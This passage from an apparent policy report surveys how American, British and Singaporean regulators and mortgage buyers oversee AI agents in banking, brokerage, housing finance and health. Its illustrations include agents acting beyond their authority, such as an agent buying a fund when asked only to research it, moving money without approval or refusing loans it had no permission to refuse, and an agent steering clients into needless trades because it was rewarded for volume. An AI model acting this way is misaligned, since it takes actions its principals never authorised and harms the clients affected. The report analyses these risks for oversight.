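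The Treasury has given banks more concrete guidance. Its Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, released in February 2026 alongside the AI Lexicon, adapts a general framework from the government's standards institute for financial firms. It contains 230 control objectives, and how many apply to a firm depends on how far the firm has adopted AI. A bank can use them for an agent that SR 26-2 leaves out, because the framework covers AI in general, whether or not a system meets the definition of a model. The framework is voluntary, so an examiner could not treat a missed objective as a breach.

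### The OCC's framework for examiners

Seven months after the exclusion, the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a bulletin of 4 November, introduced a framework to help examiners evaluate how banks use AI. The OCC takes the term "super intelligence" from a recent executive order and uses it for the technologies previously called artificial intelligence, along with their promise and potential. The framework therefore covers the agents that banks use now, regardless of whether they are more intelligent than people.

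The OCC (2026) says the framework applies mainly to generative and agentic AI, because the April guidance already covers other models. It has sixteen components, grouped under purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. The OCC prepared the text with the help of AI, and a person reviewed, edited and approved it.

The part on purpose comes very close to delegated authority. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may document the following before it deploys an agent, and again after a material change:

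- what the agent is and is not designed to do
- who or what may set it to work
- which data and systems it may use
- which actions it could take
- when a person must review its work or suspend it

For the mortgage agent, such a document would state that it may approve loans up to $400,000 but may not refuse anyone. The bank would still need to build those limits into the agent's tools.

The OCC suggests classifying an agent's risk by the consequences of a failure, the degree of human oversight and the "transfer of agency", meaning how much power to act the bank has handed over. It gives less weight to technical sophistication. In its example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal documents.

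This departs from the April guidance, in which complexity adds to a model's risk and many simple rules-based programs do not count as models. The simple payment agent could fall outside SR 26-2 and still rank among a bank's riskiest systems under the OCC's approach. The newer approach seems better for agents, because a payment sent to the wrong account does the same damage however simple the software was.

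The framework describes two forms of human oversight. A human "in the loop" reviews and approves an action before it happens. A human "on the loop" watches the agent and has both the authority and the practical ability to intervene. A bank can choose between them according to how serious and reversible the action is, how autonomous the agent is and how many cases it handles. A loan officer could review and approve twenty refusals a day, but nobody could review twenty thousand card payments. Oversight "on the loop" depends heavily on the practical ability to intervene, because an agent can finish a payment before the person watching notices a problem.

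According to Morrison Foerster, examiners may treat an agent's broad permissions and access to tools as part of a bank's exposure to cyberattack, since an intruder who takes over an agent can do whatever the agent can do. Banks may monitor both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. For more autonomous uses, they may also test whether they can detect a failure, contain it and carry on with essential work.

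The framework is less exact about records. It has a component on documentation and auditability, and its section on data covers lineage, prompts and logs. A bank could satisfy much of this by showing where its data came from and keeping the agent's outputs. Action lineage would also require the bank to link the income figure to the refusal.

The OCC's framework sets no new requirements or expectations for banks. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that banks are not expected to assess themselves against it. Examiners should also not treat AI as a separate category of risk. Nearly every suggestion in the framework contains "may" or "could".

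Banks will probably prepare for it anyway, because an examiner with sixteen components to consider is likely to ask about some of them, and a bank that cannot say what its agent is permitted to do will make a poor impression. But to compel a change, the examiner still needs another legal basis, such as a breach of law or an unsafe practice.

The framework also belongs to one agency, whose examiners supervise national banks and federal savings associations, including most of the largest American lenders. State agencies supervise about 79% of the country's banks, and in September their umbrella group published its own list of questions, documents and risk tiers for examining AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). Many of these banks are small, so the 79% is a poor measure of their share of the country's banking.

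### Britain

British supervisors have more room than American ones to treat an agent as a model. The PRA's model risk principles, in force since May 2024, define a model as a quantitative method whose output may be qualitative or numerical. An agent that recommends refusing a loan fits that definition more easily than the American one, which requires a quantitative estimate. The PRA also asks banks to consider applying relevant parts of their model controls to important rules-based systems that are not models, whereas the American agencies excluded most such systems.

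The principles formally apply only to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need, which leaves out many smaller lenders. The PRA also wrote them before banks had begun to use agents widely.

Britain makes individual executives responsible in a way that American model guidance does not. Under the Senior Managers regime, banks assign responsibilities to named executives, and regulators can take action against an executive who fails to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in his or her area. If an agent exceeds its authority, the regulator knows whom to ask about the agent's limits. The executive also has a strong personal reason to keep good records. However, the regime does not specify which steps are reasonable for a system that decides its own next action, and UK Finance complains about this kind of uncertainty.

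The FCA's Mills Review of June 2026 raises a different problem, which is that customers may use their own agents to deal with a bank. If a customer's agent asks the bank to move her savings, she is the principal, whereas most discussion of delegated authority assumes that the bank is the principal and can set the limits. The bank has to establish that the agent is hers and that she permitted this transfer, but a technology company that has no contract with the bank may hold the record of what she permitted.

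In discussing resilience, the OCC's framework briefly mentions the same situation, in which outside agents deal with a bank through the bank's own channels. British payment rules already help with part of the problem by requiring strong checks on who is paying. Those checks can confirm that the customer gave an agent access, but they are less good at showing whether she meant it to buy one train ticket or to manage all her travel for a year.

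Four British regulators agreed in their joint paper that existing regimes cover agents, and some of the four have no special role in finance. One of these, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), enforces consumer law across the economy and has published guidance on how that law applies to AI agents. The guidance creates no new offences, but since April 2025 the CMA has been able to decide without going to court that a company has broken consumer law, and to fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. If a retailer's agent misleads customers about refunds, the retailer could therefore face a large fine even though no sector regulator licenses the retailer.

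Consumer law is less useful to the mortgage applicant who was refused. It deals well with misleading statements and unfair terms, but only indirectly with whether an agent had permission to refuse her.

Anand and colleagues report that the Bank of England and the European Central Bank are pressing banks to improve their recovery plans, because supervisors fear that AI could seriously disrupt financial markets sooner than they had expected. In October, one senior executive at a large European bank worried about major damage within six months. That is one person's fear, but it shows why supervisors care about recovery as well as prevention. A recovery plan helps a bank restore its services after an agent fails, but it may not help a customer whose application the agent handled wrongly a week earlier.

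### Singapore

Singapore has a framework for agents in all industries and has proposed AI guidelines for finance. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which oversees the country's digital economy, published the framework in January 2026. It focuses on how organisations should design and run the agents they deploy. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) began consulting on AI risk management guidelines for financial institutions in November 2025. These cover all kinds of AI and expressly include agents.

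| | IMDA framework | MAS guidelines, as proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Who should use it | Organisations that deploy agents, in any industry | All financial institutions |
| Technology | AI agents | AI generally, including generative AI and agents |
| Starting point | Choose suitable tasks and limit what the agent can do | Find out where the institution uses AI and how much each use matters |
| People | Set points at which a person must approve an action | Make the board and senior management responsible for AI risk |
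| Legal force | Voluntary | Not binding, but MAS can take observance into account |

A Singaporean bank with an AI agent for mortgages could use the MAS proposals and the IMDA framework together. Under the proposals, the bank would list the agent in an inventory of its AI and rate the agent's importance by the harm it could do, its complexity and how much the bank relies on it. An agent with a high rating would need stronger controls throughout its life, from testing to monitoring. The IMDA framework would help with those controls. For example, the bank could restrict the agent to certain tools and data, and require a loan officer's approval before any refusal.

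IMDA also asks organisations to inform and train the people who use agents. That matters because a loan officer who has watched an agent get five hundred files right may approve the next one without reading it. The required approval would then provide little oversight, even though the bank's records would show that a person made the decision.

The July 2026 white paper on runtime safeguards deals with keeping an agent within its limits while it works. An inventory shows only that the agent exists, and a design document only sets out what it may do.

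None of the three texts is law, but the MAS guidelines would carry more weight than the others. Breaching MAS guidelines is not an offence in itself, yet MAS can consider how well an institution follows them when it assesses that institution's risk. SR 26-2, by contrast, states that American banks will face no criticism for departing from it.

If the income-checking vendor is not a financial institution, it may decline to use the IMDA framework, and MAS has to rely mainly on the bank to impose limits on the vendor's agent.

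### International practices

Banks that operate in all three countries benefit when their supervisors ask for roughly the same things. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together central banks, finance ministries and regulators from the major economies, consulted in 2026 on sound practices for financial firms that adopt AI. The FSB can't make law or discipline a bank, so its practices would affect a mortgage agent in Ohio or Singapore only if the lender chose to follow them or the lender's supervisor adopted them.

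## Securities regulators

American securities regulators have no binding rule specifically for AI agents. They apply their general rules on supervision, records and the treatment of clients, which were mostly written for work done by people. An older rule directly limits automated trading by requiring brokers to check orders before they reach the market.

### FINRA and the SEC

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) is the federal agency that regulates securities markets. The SEC and FINRA, a private body funded by the industry, both supervise broker-dealers, which trade securities for clients or for themselves. FINRA oversees about 3,184 brokerage firms and more than 639,000 registered representatives, according to *SEC's 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus* (Almazora, 2026). It can fine, suspend or expel firms that break its rules. The SEC generally has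 to approve those rules, and it also inspects FINRA's main programmes and reviews some of its examinations.

A firm that only gives investment advice usually answers to the SEC or a state regulator, and FINRA's guidance on agents does not apply to it.

### FINRA's advice on agents

FINRA first discussed the risks of agents in its 2026 oversight report, released on 9 December 2025, according to Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). FINRA's *GenAI*, the chapter that covers agents, lists seven risks. The examples below are illustrations and do not come from FINRA.

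| Risk | What it could look like at a broker |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | An agent transfers a client's money and nobody has approved the transfer |
| Scope and authority | A client asks an agent to research a fund, and the agent buys it |
| Auditability and transparency | An agent dismisses a warning about suspicious trades after forty steps, and staff can't work out why |
| Data sensitivity | An agent enters a client's account number in an outside search tool |
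| Domain knowledge | A general-purpose agent misunderstands the tax rules for a retirement account |
| Rewards and reinforcement | Developers reward an agent for trading volume, so it suggests needless trades |
| Risks of all generative AI, such as bias and invented facts | An agent makes up a bond's interest rate and relies on it |

An agent with badly designed rewards could harm clients without exceeding its delegated authority. If a broker permits an agent to suggest trades, the agent stays within that authority even when it suggests needless ones. Limits on authority therefore can't replace duties to the client.

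FINRA's suggestions are less specific than the risks it describes. It says firms may wish to consider how to monitor an agent's access to systems and data, where a person should review its work, how to track its actions and decisions, and how to restrict what it does. For all generative AI, FINRA also suggests storing prompts and outputs and recording which model version the firm used and when. These records are useful for agents because the same instructions can produce different actions after a vendor updates the underlying model.

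Elsewhere in the 2026 report, FINRA (2025) describes effective practices it has seen at firms. One is giving every account, including the "non-human accounts" that software uses to log in, only the access it needs. Some firms also keep an inventory of their vendors' software and assess whether those vendors use generative AI.

In January 2026, after FINRA staff had spoken to many firms, Ruppert described six types of agent that brokers were beginning to explore. Some talk with users and carry out their requests, while others write software, investigate possible fraud, monitor trading for misconduct or run business processes across several systems. The sixth type, trade execution agents, can analyse the market, devise a strategy and place the trades themselves. He did not say how many firms used each type.

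FINRA released its 2027 oversight report on 7 December 2026. A quarter of member firms have told FINRA that they use generative AI, twice the share of a year before (Almazora, 2026, *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*). The share using agents is presumably smaller, since that figure covers all generative AI. FINRA now warns that agents can drift beyond their intended scope and compound a model's hallucinations.

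The new suggestions are much more concrete and include narrow system access, detailed activity logs and clear authority to shut an agent down. FINRA also suggests keeping agents out of systems for trading, making payments or changing accounts. This is hard to reconcile with the trade execution agents in Ruppert's post, which need access to trading systems. FINRA may intend this restriction as a starting point for most firms, in which case a firm that lets an agent trade should expect questions about what controls it uses instead.

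Like FINRA's earlier guidance, these suggestions do not bind a firm by themselves. To discipline a firm, FINRA has to show that the firm broke a rule. Still, Goodwin (2026) calls the 2026 report a key signal of where FINRA will direct its resources in the next round of examinations.

### Supervision

The relevant rule would often be FINRA Rule 3110, which requires firms to have a reasonably designed supervisory system. The system must cover "the activities of each associated person" (FINRA, *3110. Supervision*). Associated persons are, roughly, the people who run a firm or work for it. An AI agent is not one of them, so on a narrow reading the firm would have to supervise only the employees who use the agent.

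Other parts of the rule make that reading hard to defend. FINRA's *Supervision* requires a firm's written procedures to cover its types of business as well as its people. The firm must also put a registered principal in charge of each type of business that requires registration. In FINRA's rules, "principal" means a licensed supervisor, not the person for whom an agent acts. If an agent takes over customer transfers from a clerk, the firm still needs procedures for transfers and a supervisor responsible for them. The firm keeps final responsibility and cannot shift the blame to the agent's vendor.

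It is less clear what makes supervision of an agent "reasonably designed". The law firm DLA Piper (2025) infers from the 2026 report that FINRA expects at least some human oversight, adapted quality checks or both. Another firm, Baker Donelson, advises brokers that they must be able to explain what an agent decided and why if it can act without human approval. This goes further than FINRA, which only suggests considering how to track decisions. The advice is still prudent, because a broker that can't explain an agent's decisions will struggle to show that it supervised them.

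The standard does not require a firm to prevent every mistake. A broker could have a reasonable system and still suffer an unauthorised transfer. But FINRA has now published the main risks twice, so a firm that ignored one of them could hardly argue that the risk was unforeseen.

### Records

SEC Rule 17a-4 sets out how long brokers must keep certain records and in what form. Rule 17a-3 requires brokers to create many of these records, such as the terms of an order, the account and the time of entry. Rule 17a-4 also covers communications relating to the firm's business. If an AI agent emails a client about an investment, the broker has to keep the email just as it would keep an employee's.

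Since the SEC amended the rule in 2022, brokers have been able to keep electronic records either in a form that nobody can alter or in a system with an audit trail. The audit trail required by the rule is a history of changes to the record itself, such as an edit to an order ticket at 3:15, and does not show why an agent placed the order.

A broker could therefore comply fully and still lack action lineage. Suppose an agent reads a research note, misunderstands it and sells a client's shares. The firm would have records of the order and any message to the client, but perhaps none connecting the sale to the note. Storing prompts and outputs, as FINRA suggests, would help. It is unclear whether Rule 17a-4 already requires this, because a prompt that one program sends to another may not count as a business communication.

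The SEC's rulemaking agenda includes possible changes to brokers' record-keeping requirements, according to Law360's *SEC's 2026 Agenda Eyes Exec Comp, Recordkeeping Reforms*. The changes could settle which of an AI agent's records a broker must keep, or they could just reduce paperwork.

### Duties to clients

The SEC's Regulation Best Interest requires brokers to put a retail customer's interests ahead of their own when making a recommendation. Almazora reports that in fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, examiners will check how brokers recommend account types, whether they weigh costs and how they evaluate reasonably available alternatives. Investment advisers owe a broader fiduciary duty, which covers the whole relationship with the client.

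These duties also cover advice from an AI agent, and compliance may be easier to test in that case. An examiner could give the agent a thousand invented clients and see how often it recommends the firm's own funds, which would be impractical with a human broker.

Regulation Best Interest applies only when a broker makes a recommendation. If a customer connects her own agent to a brokerage account and the agent picks the shares, the broker may have recommended nothing. The company that built the agent may have no licence and no duty to act in her best interest. Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee have asked SEC chairman Paul Atkins for the agency's view of brokerage and advice through agents. They wrote that agentic trading on retail platforms raises serious questions about brokers' responsibilities and "the accountability of AI developers", according to Law360's *Dem Lawmakers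 Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents*.

### The SEC's position

The SEC came closest to a rule on AI in July 2023, when it proposed one on "predictive data analytics". Brokers and advisers would have had to identify conflicts of interest in the technology they used with investors, then eliminate or neutralise the effect of any conflict that put the firm's interests first. The proposal covered almost any technology that predicts or guides investors' behaviour and was not limited to recommendations. Firms objected that it could cover ordinary spreadsheets and that existing duties already dealt with conflicts.

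The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, along with thirteen others, and said it did not intend to issue final rules on any of them. The rule would have helped with agents that steer clients towards a firm's most profitable products. It would have done much less about agents that exceed their authority, because an unauthorised trade need not involve a conflict of interest.

The SEC now relies on existing law and on its examiners. The examiners' priorities for fiscal 2027, announced on 23 October (SEC, 2026), cover more than 34,000 registered firms and other bodies. They include AI, which the SEC, like the OCC, now calls "super intelligence". Citing Morrison Foerster, Hunter (2026) explains in *Six Takeaways From the SEC’s 2027 Exam Priorities* that the previous year's priorities stressed whether firms described their AI accurately, while the new ones give more weight to defences against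 AI-enabled attacks.

For example, an examiner may be more likely to ask whether a firm would detect a fake voicemail from its chief executive ordering a transfer than whether the firm's own agent could make the transfer unprompted. Some controls reduce both risks, such as requiring a second person to confirm large transfers.

The priorities are weaker than a rule. The SEC's staff wrote in the disclaimer to *Fiscal Year 2026 Examination Priorities* (2026) that such statements have "no legal force or effect". But examiners can refer what they find to the SEC's enforcement division. They also plan to use AI in their own examinations and may find more problems as a result, according to Hunter.

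Detailed AI rules may be a long way off. In October 2026, the director of the SEC's investment management division told advisers not to wait for AI guidance, according to The Professions Cloud's *The SEC Says Don't Wait for AI Guidance* (2026).

### The market access rule and Knight Capital

The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in 2010. Some brokers had been letting clients send orders to exchanges under the broker's name with no checks on the way. The rule requires a broker with direct access to a market to have controls that block, before they reach the market:

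- orders that would take a client or the broker itself over a preset credit or capital limit
- orders that appear to be mistakes because of their price or size, or because they duplicate others
- orders for securities that the client or the broker may not trade
- orders from people or accounts that the broker has not authorised

With narrow exceptions, the broker must keep these controls under its direct and exclusive control. It must also review them regularly, and its chief executive must certify them each year.

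Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, was the first firm the SEC penalised under the rule. In the summer of 2012, Knight installed new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to the market, but a technician missed one of them. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on an old function, and on the missed server the switch still turned that function on. When trading began on 1 August, the old function kept sending orders because it did not detect that earlier ones had been filled.

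According to the SEC's 2013 order, Knight was trying to fill 212 customer orders but made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. It ended up holding roughly $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and owing $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning. It lost more than $460 million.

Knight had a $2 million limit on the account in which the unwanted shares built up, but had not connected the limit to anything that could stop an order. Before the market opened, its systems had also sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the fault. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Once trading went wrong, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which made matters worse. Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

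### From orders to other actions

The mortgage lender in the earlier example would make the same mistake as Knight if it forbade its agent to refuse anyone but let it use email freely. Following the market access rule's approach, the lender would put a check between the agent and the email system, and the agent could not change that check. The agent's vendor should not control it either. Such a check also works on agents the firm didn't choose. A broker must apply its controls to every order a customer sends through it, whether the customer or her agent wrote the order.

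The method works best for actions that resemble orders. Every order specifies a security, a quantity and whether to buy or sell, so a program can compare it with a limit almost instantly. Payments and refunds similarly have amounts and recipients, so a firm can cap each one and the daily total. The cap on the total matters because a fault may produce thousands of actions that each look normal.

Letters and advice have no common unit in which to set a limit. A lender could make refusing a loan a separate function and withhold it from the agent, but the agent could still write "we are unable to help you further" in an email that was supposed to request a pay slip. A check would have to interpret the sentence to catch this. That would probably require another AI model, which can also make mistakes, or a loan officer, who would slow the process.

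Even a good check on authority misses some errors. An order for the wrong client can be normal in size and price, so the market access rule would not block it. An income of $68,000 is also plausible, so a limit on unusual figures would not have caught the vendor's mistake.

Knight also had a strong reason to fix its controls because it bore the trading loss itself, and its penalty was less than 3% of that loss. A lender may not have the same reason. When an agent wrongly refuses a mortgage, most of the harm falls on the applicant, and the lender may never find out.

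## Housing finance

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which Congress created to keep money available for home loans, both added AI governance requirements to their contracts with lenders in 2026. A mortgage lender that wants to sell them its loans therefore has a financial reason to control its AI agents. The two companies enforce the requirements as customers, but the effect on a lender can be much like regulation.

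### Why two buyers can set rules

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bundle the mortgages they buy into securities and guarantee payment to investors if borrowers default. Selling the mortgages gives lenders money to make new loans. In most of the country, the 2026 limit on the mortgages they may buy is $832,750 for a single-family home, so the $390,000 loan in the earlier example would be under the limit.

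Nonbank lenders depend most on these sales. They have no deposits to lend, so they typically borrow to fund each mortgage and repay the debt when they sell the loan. They also fall outside the federal bank guidance that excludes agents. Their duties often come from contracts with the two companies, as National Mortgage Professional's *AI Governance in Mortgage Banking* explains.

The buyers can check compliance much as an examiner would. Freddie Mac includes its section on AI in its reviews of lenders. It can audit lenders in its apartment-building business at any time. Such a lender has five business days to answer a draft report with a plan for fixing each problem. If it doesn't fix them in time, Freddie Mac can put it on probation, suspend it or end the relationship.

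Contract terms can change quickly because a buyer can announce new ones without the public consultation that usually precedes a federal rule. But an applicant is not a party to the contract and generally can't enforce it.

The buyers' interests also differ from hers. If the vendor's agent had turned $68,000 into $86,000, the lender might have approved a loan that the borrower could not afford and sold it to Fannie Mae, which could then have demanded that the lender buy it back. The reverse error costs Fannie Mae nothing directly, because it never owns a loan that the lender refused to make. The AI terms cover systems that lenders use to originate the loans they sell, so they cover an agent that handles every application, but the buyer has much less reason to look for wrongful refusals than for bad approvals.

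### The regulator behind the buyers

The Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA) regulates Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and took control of both during the 2008 financial crisis. It does not supervise the lenders that sell mortgages to them. In February 2022, FHFA issued what it calls the first public guidance from an American financial regulator specifically about AI and machine learning.

FHFA addressed that bulletin, *Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Risk Management* (2022), to the two companies and uses it when examining them. It asks them to keep an inventory of their AI, including AI inside products they buy, to assign people responsibility for the results, and to have all AI models validated. It also asks them to have contingency plans, including ways to override an automated process by hand.

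FHFA wrote the bulletin before agents were widely used, but it recognised that AI lets firms rely on decisions with "significantly less human involvement". It also listed the loss of data lineage as a risk. Data lineage, the part of action lineage that tracks a figure's source and changes, could show where $86,000 became $68,000. FHFA revised the bulletin in May 2025, according to Best Law Firms' *Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac Set New AI Standards for Mortgage Lenders*.

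The buyers' contracts now place similar expectations on lenders, who have to pass some of them on to their vendors. FHFA can therefore influence an income-checking company it has no direct power to examine, if each party in between meets its obligations.

### Freddie Mac's requirements

Freddie Mac's *Bulletin 2025-16* (2025) announced an AI governance framework for single-family lenders, which finance homes with one to four units. The bulletin has only a short paragraph on AI. The requirements are in the company's guide for sellers and servicers and took effect on 3 March 2026. Freddie Mac's *Appendix B to April 21, 2026 Bulletin* (2026) contains closely matching terms for lenders on apartment buildings, which took effect on 1 July.

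Cooley's *Fannie Mae Issues AI/ML Governance Framework for Sellers and Servicers* and National Mortgage News' *Freddie Mac issues updates mandating AI governance* summarise most of the single-family duties. A lender that uses AI must:

- have policies for identifying, measuring and managing AI risks, with approval from senior managers such as the chief information officer or chief risk officer
- build the characteristics of "trustworthy" AI into its practices, and decide how much risk management it needs in light of its own tolerance for risk
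- assess its systems for specific attacks, such as data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data a system learns from
- monitor its systems for declining performance and bias
- carry out regular internal and external audits, including audits against two named security standards
- separate duties to prevent conflicts of interest, and document who is responsible for what
- tell Freddie Mac on request which AI it uses, for what purpose and how
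- compensate Freddie Mac for losses that result from the lender's use of AI

Parts of Freddie Mac's AI requirements come almost word for word from a voluntary AI framework published by NIST, the government's standards institute. Freddie Mac has in effect made some of that framework compulsory for any lender that uses AI and wants to sell it mortgages. But the borrowed language is so general that a lender can have "transparent" policies for managing AI risk without having decided whether its agent may refuse anyone a loan.

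Monitoring is more likely to help the applicant in the example. A lender that regularly compared a sample of the vendor's figures with pay slips might notice swapped digits. The security audits are less suited to catching this kind of mistake, since a secure agent can still misread a document.

Freddie Mac's terms for apartment lenders impose an unusually strict duty to compensate it for losses that arise "directly or indirectly" from the use of AI. The duty applies regardless of fault and whether or not anyone could have foreseen the losses. Supervising its agent well would not release a lender from this duty, whereas a broker can defend itself to FINRA by showing that its supervision was reasonable. This gives lenders a good reason to limit what an agent can do, but the compensation goes to Freddie Mac and not to a borrower whom the agent has harmed.

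### Fannie Mae's requirements

Fannie Mae announced its own terms for single-family lenders in Lender Letter LL-2026-04 on 8 April 2026, and they took effect on 6 August. They are shorter and leave more to the lender. Fannie Mae's *Governance framework on use of artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) requires a lender to have policies and procedures for developing, using and maintaining AI, and to communicate them to the staff concerned. The policies must reflect the law, the lender's risk tolerance and the characteristics of trustworthy AI. They must also have an owner, who reviews them at least once a year against the law and industry best practices. The lender must also meet Fannie Mae's separate information security requirements.

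Fannie Mae's vendor requirement matters most in the mortgage example. A lender must manage its vendors' use of AI in a way "no less protective" than Fannie Mae's terms for the lender itself. Fannie Mae does not need a contract with the income-checking company, because it can hold the lender responsible for governing that company's agent. Freddie Mac's general rules on third parties have a similar effect, according to National Mortgage Professional's *AI Vendor Audits* (2026).

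Many vendors offer lenders a SOC 2 report, in which an outside auditor assesses matters such as security and confidentiality. In the article, a mortgage lawyer argues that this is no longer enough, because the report does not cover how a vendor tests for unfair lending or whether it warns customers before it retrains a model. The lawyer advises lenders to obtain logs that record the time, model version, output and application for each use. A lender could use these logs to find out when the $68,000 figure first appeared. However, this is only a recommendation, and vendors may refuse to provide the logs.

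Fannie Mae can also ask a lender which types of AI it uses, why and how it uses them, and what safeguards it has. It can request "such other information as Fannie Mae may require", a phrase broad enough to cover the record of an agent's work on a particular loan.

Fannie Mae updated the letter on 21 October 2026. Its list of notices, *Servicing Policy Communications*, gives the date of the update but does not describe the change. The requirements above come from the April version.

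On 1 July, Fannie Mae sent essentially the same terms to lenders that finance apartment buildings, in its *Governance framework on use of artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026). The terms took effect 120 days later, on 29 October.

A lender that sells to both companies has to satisfy the stricter terms of each, and may also face state AI laws such as Colorado's. In June 2026 the Mortgage Bankers Association, the lenders' trade body, called for a unified framework. One set of terms would reduce some duplicated work, particularly for small lenders with no AI specialists. But merely merging the existing terms would do little for applicants, because neither company tells lenders what an agent may do.

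### How far the terms reach agents

FHFA's 2022 bulletin, Freddie Mac's terms for apartment lenders and Fannie Mae's April and July letters do not mention AI agents, nor do the published summaries of Freddie Mac's single-family terms. These texts cover agents only under the broad term "AI/ML" (artificial intelligence and machine learning).

That term is probably broad enough to cover an agent built on a language model, which uses machine learning by any ordinary definition. *Mortgage Sellers and Servicers* (2026), from the compliance software company Ncontracts, tells lenders that Freddie Mac's requirements apply to AI anywhere in the process, including income calculation, chatbots and payment processing. So a bank's mortgage agent can be outside the bank supervisors' guidance on models and still be subject to the contract under which the bank sells its loans.

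None of the texts requires a lender to set out which actions an AI system may take. Freddie Mac's security rules for apartment lenders come closest. They call for "least privilege", meaning that each user has only the access needed for the job. In the mortgage example, this might keep the agent out of the payroll system. It would not stop the agent from emailing the refusal, because the agent needs its email access for other work.

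The record-keeping requirements are also general. Freddie Mac expects apartment lenders to keep logs that identify significant user access or system activity. A plain log could meet that standard without providing action lineage. Fannie Mae could ask how the income figure led to the refusal, but its AI terms do not require lenders to record that connection. Best Law Firms warns that vendors' systems do not always keep prompts, outputs and usage logs by default, so the lender may have nothing to hand over.

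### Reasons for refusing credit

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars discrimination in lending and, unlike the buyers' contracts, entitles applicants to know why a lender refused them. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, the lender must give its specific, principal reasons, either with the refusal or when the applicant asks. A statement that the applicant failed to meet the lender's internal standards or reach a required score is not enough.

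A lender has the same duty to notify a loan applicant whether a loan officer or an agent refuses her, even if the agent did not have permission to do so. If an agent writes only that the lender is "unable to help", the lender still has to send a proper notice.

In the mortgage example, the notice might give "income insufficient for amount of credit requested", a reason from the regulation's own sample form. That reason is specific, and the applicant may well suspect a mistake because she knows what she earns. But the lender does not have to tell her that it used a figure of $68,000. If the vendor counts as a consumer reporting agency under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the notice must also identify the vendor, and she can dispute the figure directly with the vendor.

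Agents can make it harder for lenders to give accurate reasons for refusing credit. The reasons must be the ones the lender relied on, and an agent may have read thirty documents before deciding. If the lender later asks a language model to explain the refusal, the model can produce a plausible reason that played no part in the decision. A lawyer writing in National Mortgage Professional argues that reasons generated afterwards do not meet the standard, and that a lender should not use a model for credit decisions if the vendor cannot connect its output to real reasons.

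The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau revised Regulation B in 2026 but left the duty to give specific reasons unchanged. The revision, in force since July, removed disparate impact, the principle that a practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group, even unintentionally. This matters for agents because many of their errors are unintended. If an income-checking agent misread foreign documents more often than American ones, lenders might refuse immigrants from some countries more often. A claim under Regulation B would now generally have to show that the lender treated them differently on purpose.

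Disparate impact claims remain possible under the Fair Housing Act and some state laws, according to Best Law Firms. In February 2026, FHFA repealed its own 2024 fair lending rule, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FHFA finalizes repeal of fair lending rule* (2026).

A lender can comply with Fannie Mae's terms and still break lending law, as National Mortgage Professional's *The Real AI Deadline Isn’t August 6* points out to mortgage executives.

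### Licensed loan officers

Under the SAFE Act of 2008, someone who takes applications for home loans and offers or negotiates terms for pay generally needs a state licence, which requires a background check, training and an exam. Bank employees who do this work register instead.

Congress wrote the Act for individuals, so an AI agent cannot hold a licence. The consequences are less clear when an agent does some of a loan officer's work. Checking pay slips or comparing an application with the lender's criteria is closer to processing or underwriting, which unlicensed employees can often do under a licensed person's supervision. Suggesting a lower rate in exchange for a larger fee is much closer to negotiating. A cautious lender would have a licensed loan officer handle that conversation, or at least approve the offer before the borrower sees it.

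A separate federal rule requires lenders to put the name of the loan officer with primary responsibility on the main loan documents. Even if an AI agent handles most of the application, the documents for an approved mortgage will normally name a person. An applicant who is refused may never receive those documents, and so may not be given a name.

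## Health regulators

American health law splits oversight of an AI agent among three sets of authorities. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software, and generally has to authorise the riskier ones for a stated use before anyone may sell them. Its parent department, Health and Human Services (HHS), certifies software that holds patients' records, and HHS's Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) sets rules for public health insurance. The states decide who may diagnose and prescribe. An agent that reads a patient's record, chooses a drug and sends the prescription could fall under all three.

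### When software is a medical device

Software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The FDA can infer that intention from the label, the advertising and the design. A hospital agent that only books appointments or sends bills is not a device, because Congress excluded administrative software from the definition in 2016.

Congress also excluded some clinical decision support, which is software that helps health professionals decide what to do for a patient. In January 2026 the agency revised its reading of that exclusion in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Software has to meet four conditions to qualify:

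- It does not analyse medical images, or signals from tests and monitors.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's history or a treatment guideline.
- It supports a health professional or gives that person recommendations.
- It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that he or she need not rely mainly on the software.

A program that suggests blood pressure drugs to a doctor and gives its reasons could meet all four criteria. If it gave the same advice directly to patients, it would generally count as a device, according to the training organisation CITI Program.

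The 2026 guidance is more lenient than the 2022 version it replaced. According to ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices*, the FDA now says it will not enforce device requirements against software that gives a doctor a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This helps developers, but the FDA could reverse an enforcement policy much more easily than Congress could change the statute.

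The exclusion suits software that advises. An agent that sends a prescription to a pharmacy by itself would struggle to meet the last two conditions, because it has given no professional a recommendation to review. The same software might therefore fall outside device regulation while a doctor approves each prescription, then become a device when the doctor stops.

### Intended use and later changes

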